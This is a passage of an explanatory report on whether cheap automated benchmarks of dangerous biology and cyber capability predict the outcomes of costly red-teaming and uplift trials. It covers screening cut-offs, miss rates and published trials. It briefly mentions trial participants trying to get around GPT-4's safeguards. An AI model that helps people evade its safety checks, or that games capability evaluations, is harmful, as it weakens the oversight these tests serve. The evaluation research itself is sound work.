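# Do cheap automated benchmark scores predict the results of expert red-teaming and uplift trials?

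## The cheap tests, the costly assessments and what counts as a miss

Before releasing a large AI model, developers and government institutes try to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. In automated tests, the model answers questions or completes exercises, and a program marks the results. In assessments by people, specialists probe the model with their own methods, or experimenters compare volunteers who use the model with volunteers who don't. Because these assessments are slow and expensive, some evaluators run the automated tests first and use the scores to decide which models need further assessment. A test used this way is called a screen, and the score below which a model is cleared without further assessment is the cut-off. The risk with any screen is that a model scores below the cut-off and is released, even though an assessment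 by people would have raised alarm.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a screen of this sort. Every covered model first goes through automated tests, called "Scalable Evaluations", for which OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. If the scores stay below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming or a biology laboratory study. When OpenAI announced the framework, it said it relied on automated tests because its releases were becoming more frequent.

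METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has drafted a stricter version for developers whose models lag behind the leading ones. Under its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a model that reaches the cut-off on any listed test must undergo a fuller evaluation. The template leaves the cut-offs for each developer to fill in. METR advises setting them well below the scores of human experts and calls simple tests "only an approximate proxy" for risky capabilities.

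### Tests that a program marks

A knowledge test is a fixed set of questions that a model answers alone. One of the best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). A harmless question of the same form would ask which part of a cell produces most of its energy and offer four answers. The program takes the letter the model rates most probable as its answer, so blind guessing earns 25%. The first release held 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget hazardous knowledge, lists 3,668, including 1,273 on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

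Li and colleagues reason that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, while a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine that knowledge into a working sequence of steps. Using a benchmark as a screen depends on this reasoning. They checked the first half of the claim with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models, tested before and after a procedure for removing hazardous knowledge, scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones. This check compared only two sets of questions, so it did not measure what a person could do with the model.

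The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to practical work, since its questions concern laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Its answers are also much harder to guess. Each question has between four and ten statements, and the model must pick out all the true ones, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Tossing a coin for each statement would give the right answer to a four-statement question once in 16 tries and to a ten-statement question about once in a thousand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the questions that need no images. Evaluators often compare a model's score with an expert baseline like this one, which is the score human specialists reach on the same test. What the baseline means depends on the conditions under which the experts worked.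 Zhang, Knight and colleagues report that their experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

LAB-Bench, a third collection, covers practical tasks in the life sciences. One part, ProtocolQA, has questions about laboratory procedures, and METR's template lists the human expert score on it as 79%. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such evaluations, that OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones to make them harder and more realistic. A cut-off taken from one version would mean little on the other, even though both are called ProtocolQA.

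In automated agentic tasks, the model has to act. In a capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise long used for training and competition, the goal is to recover a hidden string of characters. A very easy one might involve unscrambling a practice file to find the phrase inside. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such tasks from four professional-level competitions. The model receives a description and some starting files, writes a command, reads what an isolated computer returns, and repeats this until it submits an answer. A program compares the answer with the key and awards 1 or 0. *Cybench* measures difficulty by the time the fastest human team needed, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The edition that *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used has 39 tasks, allows three submissions on each and averages the scores over three runs.

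A cyber range is a larger test in which the model attempts a whole chain of steps on a simulated computer network. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs one called The Last Ones. It is a single task with 32 steps, scored by the share of steps the model completes (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The score therefore includes partial progress, which a capture-the-flag task would record only as a failure.

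### Assessments that need people

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet, and an uplift trial measures it by experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025 and randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The first task was harmless: use a pipette to dilute a yellow food dye into a series of 15 samples, each within 5% of its target. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group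 had produced them.

Some uplift trials can be run without a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues had novices, with or without models, answer written questions and work through long problems at a computer. The novices had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting uses of the word "uplift". The UK institute ties it to what bad actors could do in the real world, while OpenAI has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another. In a trial, uplift means that people perform better, so a rise in a model's own score does not count.

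Expert red-teaming is the least structured of the four. Specialists look for dangerous help however they see fit, then judge what they obtained. OpenAI describes the outside assessments it commissions as open-ended work in which independent teams use their own methods to reach a claim about a capability. For GPT-5, one topic was whether the model could produce feasible plans for laboratory work. In a harmless analogue, a microbiologist might ask a model to plan the growing of baker's yeast, press it wherever the plan is vague, and write a reasoned opinion on whether a beginner could have followed it. Another microbiologist might have asked different questions.

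### What "cheap" means

Automated tests can be expensive to build. In a February 2026 post, METR put the cost of LAB-Bench, one of the standard knowledge tests, at $2.9 million, compared with $1.9 million for the Active Site trial, the largest laboratory trial. It put the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million. WMDP cost more than $200,000.

Once a test exists, evaluators can run it on each new model for the price of computing time, while a trial needs volunteers again. The saving depends on how long the test stays informative. The cost of building LAB-Bench is $145,000 per model if evaluators use it on 20 models, but $580,000 if models outgrow it after five. Tests stop being informative when they become saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for the test to distinguish them. According to METR's post, models overtake the experts on most biology tests within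 months, which brings the yearly cost of tests and trials closer together. Most of a trial's costs are also fixed, so including another model adds little once the volunteers are there.

Agentic tasks are also expensive to run. Computing budgets for language models are counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. McFadyen and colleagues used data from 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs per task and a limit of 50 million tokens per run, which allows up to 17.75 billion tokens for one model. On The Last Ones, the limit was 100 million tokens per run. Setting a lower limit saves money, but a model may then score low because of the budget rather than its ability.

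Time is probably a stronger reason for screening than money. According to METR's post, developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing training and a planned release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, including preparation, and four new leading models appeared while it was running. Developers can't fit a trial that long between training and release. METR proposes running a separate series of regular trials, with automated tests for each model in between.

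Saturation also makes benchmarks less useful for screening. Until recently a developer could cite a score below that of human experts as evidence that its model was safe. Leading models now beat the experts on most of the biology tests, so a cut-off at the expert baseline sends nearly all of them on to a costly assessment. Such a screen hardly ever misses a dangerous model, but it saves almost nothing. It still has some use for developers whose models are further behind, and on harder tests where leading models score below the cut-off, though models can catch up quickly. In 2024 the best models that Zhang, Perry and colleagues tested without hints solved only cybersecurity tasks that had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes or less. By spring 2026, as McFadyen and colleagues note, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed both of the UK institute's cyber ranges from start to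 finish.

### Four outcomes and two error rates

In an invented example, evaluators have 100 models, and a costly assessment of all of them would find 10 dangerous. On the automated test, 30 models score above the cut-off, and 8 of those are dangerous. Each model falls into one of four cells.

| | Costly assessment finds it dangerous | Costly assessment does not find it dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
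| **Score above the cut-off (sent on for assessment)** | 8 true positives | 22 false positives | 30 |
| **Score below the cut-off (cleared)** | 2 false negatives | 68 true negatives | 70 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The misses are the two false negatives. Two different rates describe them, and they are easy to confuse because they share a numerator. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous models that the screen clears:

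false-negative rate = 2 / (2 + 8) = 20%

The false omission rate is the share of cleared models that are dangerous:

false omission rate = 2 / (2 + 68) ≈ 3%

A developer who wants its screen to look good will prefer the 3% false omission rate. That figure is a fair estimate of the risk that a particular cleared model is dangerous, but it is low mainly because dangerous models are rare in the example. Suppose that 30 of the 100 models were dangerous, and that the screen still missed a fifth of them and flagged the same proportion of the harmless ones. It would then clear about 59 models, 6 of them dangerous, and the false omission rate would rise to about 10%. Since models grow more capable each year, a low false omission rate in the past is a poor guide to the next batch. The false-negative rate is closer to a property of the screen, although it too can shift if next year's dangerous models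 differ from this year's. In its framework, OpenAI asks for evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of dangerous models that the test catches (8 of 10 in the example), which equals one minus the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous (8 of 30).

False positives matter too, because each of the 22 harmless models in the example uses up an assessment that finds nothing. Evaluators can always reduce misses by lowering the cut-off, and METR's requirement that a model stay below the cut-off on every test has a similar effect. But if the cut-off is low enough, every model goes on to the costly assessment and the cheap tests no longer screen any out.

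To fill in the table, someone has to run the costly assessment on models that the screen would have cleared. A developer that follows its own screen assesses only the 30 models above the line and learns that 8 are dangerous. It doesn't assess the other 70, because the screen is meant to save that effort. The lower row then has only a total, so neither error rate can be calculated.

A trial yields a number, such as the ratio between two groups' success rates, and somebody must decide how large a number counts as dangerous. OpenAI's framework describes its "High" level in biology as "meaningful" help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021, which leaves room for argument. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to state what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. Even a clear trial result can be wrong. METR notes in its post that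 a trial measures the model's ability together with the volunteers' skill in using it, so volunteers who use a model clumsily may make it look safer than it is. A false negative is therefore a miss relative to the costly assessment, and if that assessment tends to understate the danger, the true number of misses is larger.

Trials can also be hard to use for verdicts because they may test several models together. Volunteers in the Active Site trial could switch freely among three developers' models, so the result applies to the whole group and cannot be used to place any one model in a cell of the table.

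### Three results that a score might predict

A model can be called dangerous on the basis of at least three observations. People using it may write better answers or plans, people using it or the model acting alone may succeed in a laboratory or on a network, or an expert who has examined it may judge it dangerous. The same screening test has a separate false-negative rate for each observation.

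Written answers should be the easiest results to predict from benchmark scores. Zhang, Knight and colleagues took many of their tasks from the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, so models working alone and novices using models answered the same kind of question and were graded with the same answer key. Even so, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, presumably because people asked poor questions or overrode good advice.

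Bench work also requires manual skill. A knowledge test can include a question about how much dye and water make a solution of a tenth the strength. In the Active Site trial, people had to deliver those volumes with a pipette, and so few managed it at first that the organisers introduced a looser standard on the second day. Hong and colleagues give another reason for a gap between test scores and trial results. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong reply. Both explanations imply that test scores overstate what novices can achieve. This fits the trial's main result, that volunteers with models did not complete the core sequence of tasks significantly more often than those without.

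An overstatement of this kind produces false positives, whereas a screen misses a danger when the model helps more than its score suggested. Zhang, Knight and colleagues point out that most earlier tests took a single reply from the model, but a determined person can talk to several models for hours and improve a plan step by step. So even if tests exaggerate the danger on average, they can still understate it in some cases.

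In cybersecurity, tests are closer to the feared act in one respect, because the act takes place on a computer and the model may not need a person to carry it out. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity includes automating operations from end to end. But a capture-the-flag task usually exercises one skill in a self-contained puzzle, as Zhang, Perry and colleagues acknowledge, while a real attack may chain several discoveries together. A range with 32 steps tests more of that chaining.

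An expert's judgement may follow a knowledge score fairly closely if the expert is mostly checking what the model knows. It may also be lower than the score suggests, because an expert can discount a correct answer that any textbook contains, or higher, because an expert can take seriously a partial answer that a marking program would count as wrong. *Principles and Guidelines* discusses this sort of problem as one of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability of interest or a narrow substitute that is easy to score. A test can be a valid measure of virology knowledge but a poor measure of success in a laboratory.

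A strong correlation between benchmark scores and trial results would be encouraging, but it would not make a cut-off safe, because a few models that score below the cut-off could still be dangerous. In a hypothetical example, ten models score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 on a test, and a trial rates the help each one gives on the same scale. The help equals the score for every model except the one that scores 40, which gives help worth 90. The correlation is 0.87, which most people would call strong. If help of 80 or more counts as dangerous, four models are dangerous. A cut-off at 70 catches three of them and clears the fourth, so the false-negative rate is 25%.

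A correlation may also reflect general ability more than anything specific to biology or hacking. Newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, and METR notes in its post that scores in different domains appear highly correlated. A mathematics test might then track uplift in biology about as well as a biology test does, as long as all abilities improve together. This would not hold for a model trained specially on biological data, so METR's template excludes such models from its low-cost route, whatever they score.

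The template's fuller evaluation is meant to provide stronger evidence than correlation. It calls for tasks that are prerequisites of the dangerous capability, so that a model that cannot do the task very likely lacks the capability. The failure must also persist after a serious effort to get the model to succeed, including further training and better tools. If both conditions hold, a low result is evidence of safety even without a long record of comparisons. Showing that a task is a prerequisite is difficult, because a person working with a model may find a way around a step that the model could not manage alone.

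## Biology scores against trials of written answers and plans

Trials of written work need no laboratory, so they are the easiest way to check whether a model's biology score predicts how much it helps people. The novice trial that Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026 offers the most direct comparison, because they also ran models alone on the same tests.

The study had 57 novices in two groups. Ten people from outside the sciences, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions. Each alternated between having models and having only the internet, so differences in ability between people should largely cancel out. The other 47 had scientific or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. They did coding and design tasks, usually one each, either with models or without them. The 13-hour limit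 applied only to the longest exercise, Long-Form Virology. Participants had up to 90 minutes for each question on the multiple-choice biology tests.

Participants with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds (right answers per wrong answer), so it overstates the change in accuracy. Estimated accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide but lies well above 1, which would mean no effect.

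The table lists the percentage scores that Zhang and colleagues state in their text. The Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology tests use the same all-or-nothing format as the Virology Capabilities Test. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions on many subjects. Fragment is one of three coding tasks in ABC-Bench, a set of automated agentic tasks in biology.

| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts |
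|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | – | 22.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 41.1 (average) | 31.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3 | 49.2 | 32.5 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2 | 60.5 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8 | 10.7 (average), 21.1 (best) | – |
| ABC-Bench, Fragment | 16.7 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | – | – |

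Which test showed the larger uplift depends on how uplift is measured. Scores rose more than fivefold on the Virology Capabilities Test and about fourfold on the Human Pathogen test, but the Human Pathogen test gained more percentage points (31 against 23). The improvement doesn't depend on all-or-nothing marking. Zhang and colleagues counted how many selections a participant would have had to add or remove to reach the right answer, and novices with models were closer to it at every checkpoint. Both groups scored zero on one ABC-Bench task, so it could not measure any uplift short of complete success.

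### Models alone and novices using them

On the Molecular Biology test, a model alone scored almost twice as high as novices who could consult models. On LAB-Bench, the model scored 18 points higher than these novices. Both model scores appear to come from the best single model. On the Human Pathogen test, novices with models scored almost exactly the same as the average model.

A novice who pasted each question into a model and submitted its answer would, over many questions, score about as well as the model. Novices who score lower than the model must be losing correct answers along the way, and their notes give some idea of how. About 83% of participants with models tried to verify what they were told, and about half were unsure which of several models to believe. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. When participants with models reported complete confidence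 in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

Scale Labs, which ran the trial with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, concludes that model capability alone does not determine risk. The gaps on LAB-Bench and the Molecular Biology test support this, at least for novices. But a novice who learned to trust the best model would score closer to what the same model scores alone, so the novices' lower scores are not a limit on what the model makes possible.

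A screen based on the Molecular Biology test could produce a false positive when a model outperforms its users. Suppose an evaluator flags models that reach the expert baseline of 32.5%, and considers a model dangerous if it lifts novices to the same score. The best model scores 49.2% and is flagged, but novices with models reach only 25.3%. On the Human Pathogen test, the screen and the novice results agree, since both the models and the novices using them beat the experts. The expert baselines are rough, however, because the experts had much less time per question than the novices.

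Humanity's Last Exam is the only test on which novices with models outscored the best model alone, by 27.8% to 21.1%. This is the more worrying direction, because a solo score would have understated what people could do with models. The gap could be because conversation draws more out of a model than a single prompt does. But the evidence is thin, since the trial used only 18 questions from this test and the gap amounts to about one question. A few participants also found the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

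Long-Form Virology produced no gain, and its design probably explains much of that. The researchers gave every human participant the published paper the exercise was based on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this turned a search for the right literature into a reading task, which left less for a model to contribute. The participants' instructions also omitted a required section that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria on the last part, so the researchers marked people on the other seven and models on all ten. Two of the four models they ran alone refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal counted as zero. The lack of uplift and the models' low average are therefore of little use for judging a benchmark as a screen.

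### Whether higher scores went with larger uplift

Checking whether uplift rises with the solo score across task sets requires three scores for each set: novices with the internet, novices with models, and models alone. Zhang and colleagues state all three in their text only for the Human Pathogen test, and one test can't show a trend. The scores of novices with models are a poor substitute for uplift, and they don't consistently rise with the solo scores either. Of the four tests with a stated solo score, the Molecular Biology test has the second-highest solo score and the lowest score for novices with models.

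Even a complete set of numbers would not show whether the scores can be used to screen models, because a screen compares several models on the same test, while the eight task sets compare several tests using roughly the same models. If questions about baking yeast were easier than questions about brewing yeast for both models and novices, solo scores and novices' scores with models would both be higher for baking. That would not show whether a model with a higher baking score is a better baking tutor than one with a lower score.

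The trial doesn't allow a comparison between models because participants used more than one, as they did in the Active Site trial. They could choose among Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others, and Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about a third of all messages. Participants also used Google's Deep Research tool, which writes long reports from web sources, in 37.5% of the tasks they did with models. Sorting the answers by the model each person used most wouldn't solve the problem, because people chose their own models and may have switched when the first one didn't help. A model that people turned to for the hardest questions would look worse than it was. To measure each model's uplift, researchers would have to assign each participant to one model at random.

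Mixing models makes the trial more realistic, since a malicious user wouldn't be limited to one company's product. But most of these models were among the leading ones of 2025, and a cut-off at the expert baseline would probably have sent them on for assessment. The trial therefore includes no clear case of a low-scoring model that people used effectively, which is the kind of case that matters most for false negatives.

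Such cases may be harder to find on question tests with newer models. SecureBio reports that a pre-release model it assessed exceeded all the expert scores on its static biology tests. The model also performed well on ABC-Bench but did not surpass other leading models. Its rank, and possibly whether it passed a screen, would depend on which kind of test an evaluator chose.

### When the trial uses the benchmark's own questions

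All eight task sets in the trial are themselves benchmarks. When the score and the trial result come from the same questions, some agreement between them is guaranteed.

A simple model shows how much. Let *s* be the model's solo score, *h* the score of a novice with only the internet, and *c* the share of questions on which the novice adopts the model's answer. If the novice adopts answers without regard to whether they are right, then:

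score with the model = *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

uplift = *c* × (*s* − *h*)

If people copy any of the model's answers, a higher score by the model on its own produces a larger uplift. This would be true of questions on any subject, including football.

The formula also shows that a trial of this kind measures how much of a model's knowledge ends up in a person's written answers. On the Human Pathogen test, *c* is about 1, as if novices had adopted the average model's answer every time. It is at most 0.51 on the Molecular Biology test and at most 0.70 on LAB-Bench. Both are upper limits because they assume that novices without models would have scored zero. On Humanity's Last Exam, no possible value of *c* fits, so participants must have added something of their own, whether by questioning the models, finding answers online or luck.

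The trial by Zhang and colleagues shows how much of a model's ability passes to its users, which is useful and can't be learned from a benchmark alone. But a screen is supposed to predict danger, so the benchmark questions must also represent what a malicious user would need to do. Using the same questions in the benchmark and the trial assumes that they do. High-scoring models gave large uplift, so score and uplift agree in a broad sense, but much of that agreement would have appeared even if the questions had nothing to do with weapons.

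The trial has other weaknesses. All the results on written questions come from ten people. Participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. Novices were selected based on their own account of their background, and one wrote in notes on a LAB-Bench question that they had drawn on past laboratory experience. The researchers could not rule out that people in the internet-only condition used a model elsewhere, although most who answered written questions worked on site for an hourly wage and had little reason to cheat. Secret use of models would have made the uplift look smaller than it was.

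### Trials of written plans

An evaluator can avoid the circularity by asking people to write a plan and having experts grade it, because the grading doesn't depend on benchmark questions. Several groups have run such trials, but there is usually no benchmark score for the same model to compare with the result.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research institute RAND published an early trial of this sort in 2024, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Teams acting as attackers wrote plans using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the trial had 15 teams and used models from summer 2023. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.64), meaning that if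 the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. Teams with one of the two models scored slightly lower than teams with the internet alone, and teams with the other model scored slightly higher.

With so few teams, only a very large effect would have stood out. Participants also used public versions of the models and ran into refusals. The RAND report calls the models A and B, so an outsider can't confidently match either to a knowledge-test score. Gupta and colleagues name GPT-4 as the model under test, but not whether it was A or B. The trial is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that benchmark scores predict trial results.

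OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone completed five written research tasks, and specialists from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific graded the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41, though OpenAI cautions that model users may simply have written more.

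None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison tested. The trial was also small for its purpose. With 25 people in each group, a gain must be about 0.7 standard deviations for a standard one-sided test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the correction increases the gain needed. OpenAI points out that the usual statistical methods guard against false positives, whereas a false negative may be much worse when assessing a dangerous model. The lack of a significant result in this trial therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 is not dangerous.

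Choosing a threshold for increased concern raises a similar problem. OpenAI set its threshold at an accuracy score of 8 out of 10. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI said it did not know how large an increase would matter in practice.

The biologists and students used different versions of the model, so the larger gain among biologists may not mean that experts benefit more than beginners. The biologists had a research version that answered risky questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. Refusals occurred in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the biologists'. By contrast, about 90% of the participants who had models in Zhang and colleagues' trial gave no sign in their notes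 of difficulty with safeguards. That percentage is only a rough indication, because it comes from a language model's reading of the notes, and the same procedure marked 22% of participants in the internet-only condition as having met a refusal.

This trial also cannot be compared with a benchmark, because OpenAI's account of it includes no knowledge-test score for GPT-4. A public score for the standard version would not apply to the biologists, who showed the larger gain, because they used a different version.

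Kevin Esvelt's *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) reports a smaller trial about a danger unfamiliar to the participants. Biologists with graduate training had to predict the consequences of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Those with a language model did slightly, but not significantly, worse than those without, and false statements from the models misled some of them. The trial can't be paired with a benchmark score, because ordinary biology benchmarks mainly test established knowledge and methods and have no obvious counterpart to this task. But it illustrates how a model with a good deal of biological knowledge could still fail to help.

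The RAND, OpenAI and Zhang trials are weak evidence that benchmark scores predict uplift. Biology scores rose between 2023, when models gave no significant uplift, and 2025, when they gave a lot. But participants wrote plans in the earlier trials and mostly answered set questions in the later one, so the change in task could account for much of the difference. The earlier trials were also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

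A more recent trial of plans fits the pattern less well. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, tested a model before its release on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The participants had a little relevant education but no degree in the field. One group planned with the model from the start, a second planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Subject experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter.

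Plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, and by one measure output of this quality appeared in all the domains. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. In biology, apparently expert instruction did not produce a confirmed advantage over people with a search engine. An evaluator who screened for instruction quality would therefore have flagged a risk that the trial did not confirm. However, both measures came from the same exercise, so the result doesn't test an automated score and can't count as agreement or disagreement with a benchmark.

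The design also makes one of its two estimates hard to interpret. Gupta and colleagues compared the third group's second-day plans with its first-day plans to measure how much the model improved an existing plan. No group spent a second day revising without the model, so an improvement could have come from the extra time. The comparison between people who planned with the model from the start and people who planned without it avoids this problem. A future trial could pair that comparison with benchmark scores for several models, including some that a screen would have cleared.

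## Biology scores against trials in a physical laboratory

The Active Site trial is the main evidence on whether a high biology score predicts what people can do at a laboratory bench. METR recounts that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's models because of results like this, using scores on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of problems in molecular cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA and copying the result in bacteria. A cut-off at the expert baseline would probably have flagged these models.

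Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group with models (77 people) or a group with only the internet (76 people). The models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results.

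The tasks after the pipetting exercise were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and dividing), molecular cloning, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Hong and colleagues call cell culture, cloning and virus production the core sequence, because together they model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no methods, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. But the trial was easier than a real project in other ways, because the laboratory was already equipped and participants didn't have to use the product of one task in the next.

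### Results by task

Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The table gives the percentage of people who succeeded at each task. The last two columns show the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Task | Internet only | With models | One-sided P | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with models |
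|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78 | 82 | 0.329 | – | – |
| Cell culture | 55 | 69 | 0.059 | 53 | 58 |
| Molecular cloning | 18 | 16 | 0.752 | 58.5 | 85.5 |
| Virus production | 12 | 18 | 0.192 | 42 | 63 |
| RNA measurement | 7 | 10 | 0.290 | – | – |
| **Core sequence** | 6.6 | 5.2 | 0.759 | 18.8 | 40.4 |

Cell culture shows the clearest sign of uplift. The success rate was 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This second comparison excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so it loses some of the protection of random assignment. Hong and colleagues also didn't correct for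 testing several tasks, and one P value a little under 0.05 is weak evidence by itself.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. On a typical task of this kind, the AI models multiplied the chance of success by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, according to the statistical model). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Both intervals include 1 (no effect), but the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86% for a typical task and 78% for the core sequence.

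Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. A larger share of the group with models reached 21 of them, all except the last step of cloning. Active Site's shorter summary counts 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception. These counts are less impressive than they look, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the early ones, so an early lead carries forward. Some steps are also modest, such as starting a task or requesting materials, even the wrong ones. The group with models was marginally behind on one of the preregistered milestones, in virus production. Still, the steps suggest that models helped people get started and make partial progress, which a count of finished tasks would not show.

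### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) predicted, on average, that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without models and 27% with them. These forecasts are the nearest thing to a record of what informed people inferred from the models' high scores, although the forecasters no doubt considered other things too.

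The forecasts were too high for both groups. They implied that about 21 of the 77 people with models would finish, but four did. They also implied that about nine people in the internet group would finish, but five did. So part of the error came from underestimating how hard the tasks were for any beginner, which has little to do with benchmarks.

The trial is strong evidence against the forecast uplift in percentage points, but not against the same forecast expressed as a ratio. Forecasters expected models to raise the completion rate by 15 percentage points. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, so a gain of 15 is very unlikely. As a ratio, the forecast was that models would multiply the completion rate by 2.25, which is within the confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't rule out that models more than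 double a novice's chances, as someone might have inferred from the scores.

The trial had much less statistical power than planned because so few people finished. Power is the probability of finding a statistically significant effect when an effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues had aimed for 90%, using the assumed rates in the table. They calculate that, at the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, the power was about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to about 12%) and 73% for an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%). The trial would therefore have missed a near doubling of the completion rate about two times in three.

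So the null result doesn't show that the models gave no uplift. If two more people in the group with models had finished, it would have been ahead of the internet group. The result makes a very large effect unlikely, as Active Site says, and gives some reason to doubt that models with high scores had turned beginners into competent virologists. But if an evaluator considers it dangerous to double a novice's chances, the trial doesn't settle whether these models were dangerous, and it would be a mistake to count their high scores as confirmed false positives.

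The trial could not have revealed a false negative in any case, because all its models were chosen for high scores.

Other laboratory trials add little quantitative evidence. In December 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory published a pilot in which employees with no experience of laboratory biology tried to get a common laboratory bacterium to take up a piece of DNA and make a marker molecule. The researchers compared access to an AI reasoning model with access to the internet alone, and recorded the results and how people dealt with the model, the equipment and each other. Hong and colleagues group the pilot with earlier hands-on studies that were very small, short or both, so it is useful mainly as practice in running such trials.

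### Why high scores did not lead to more success

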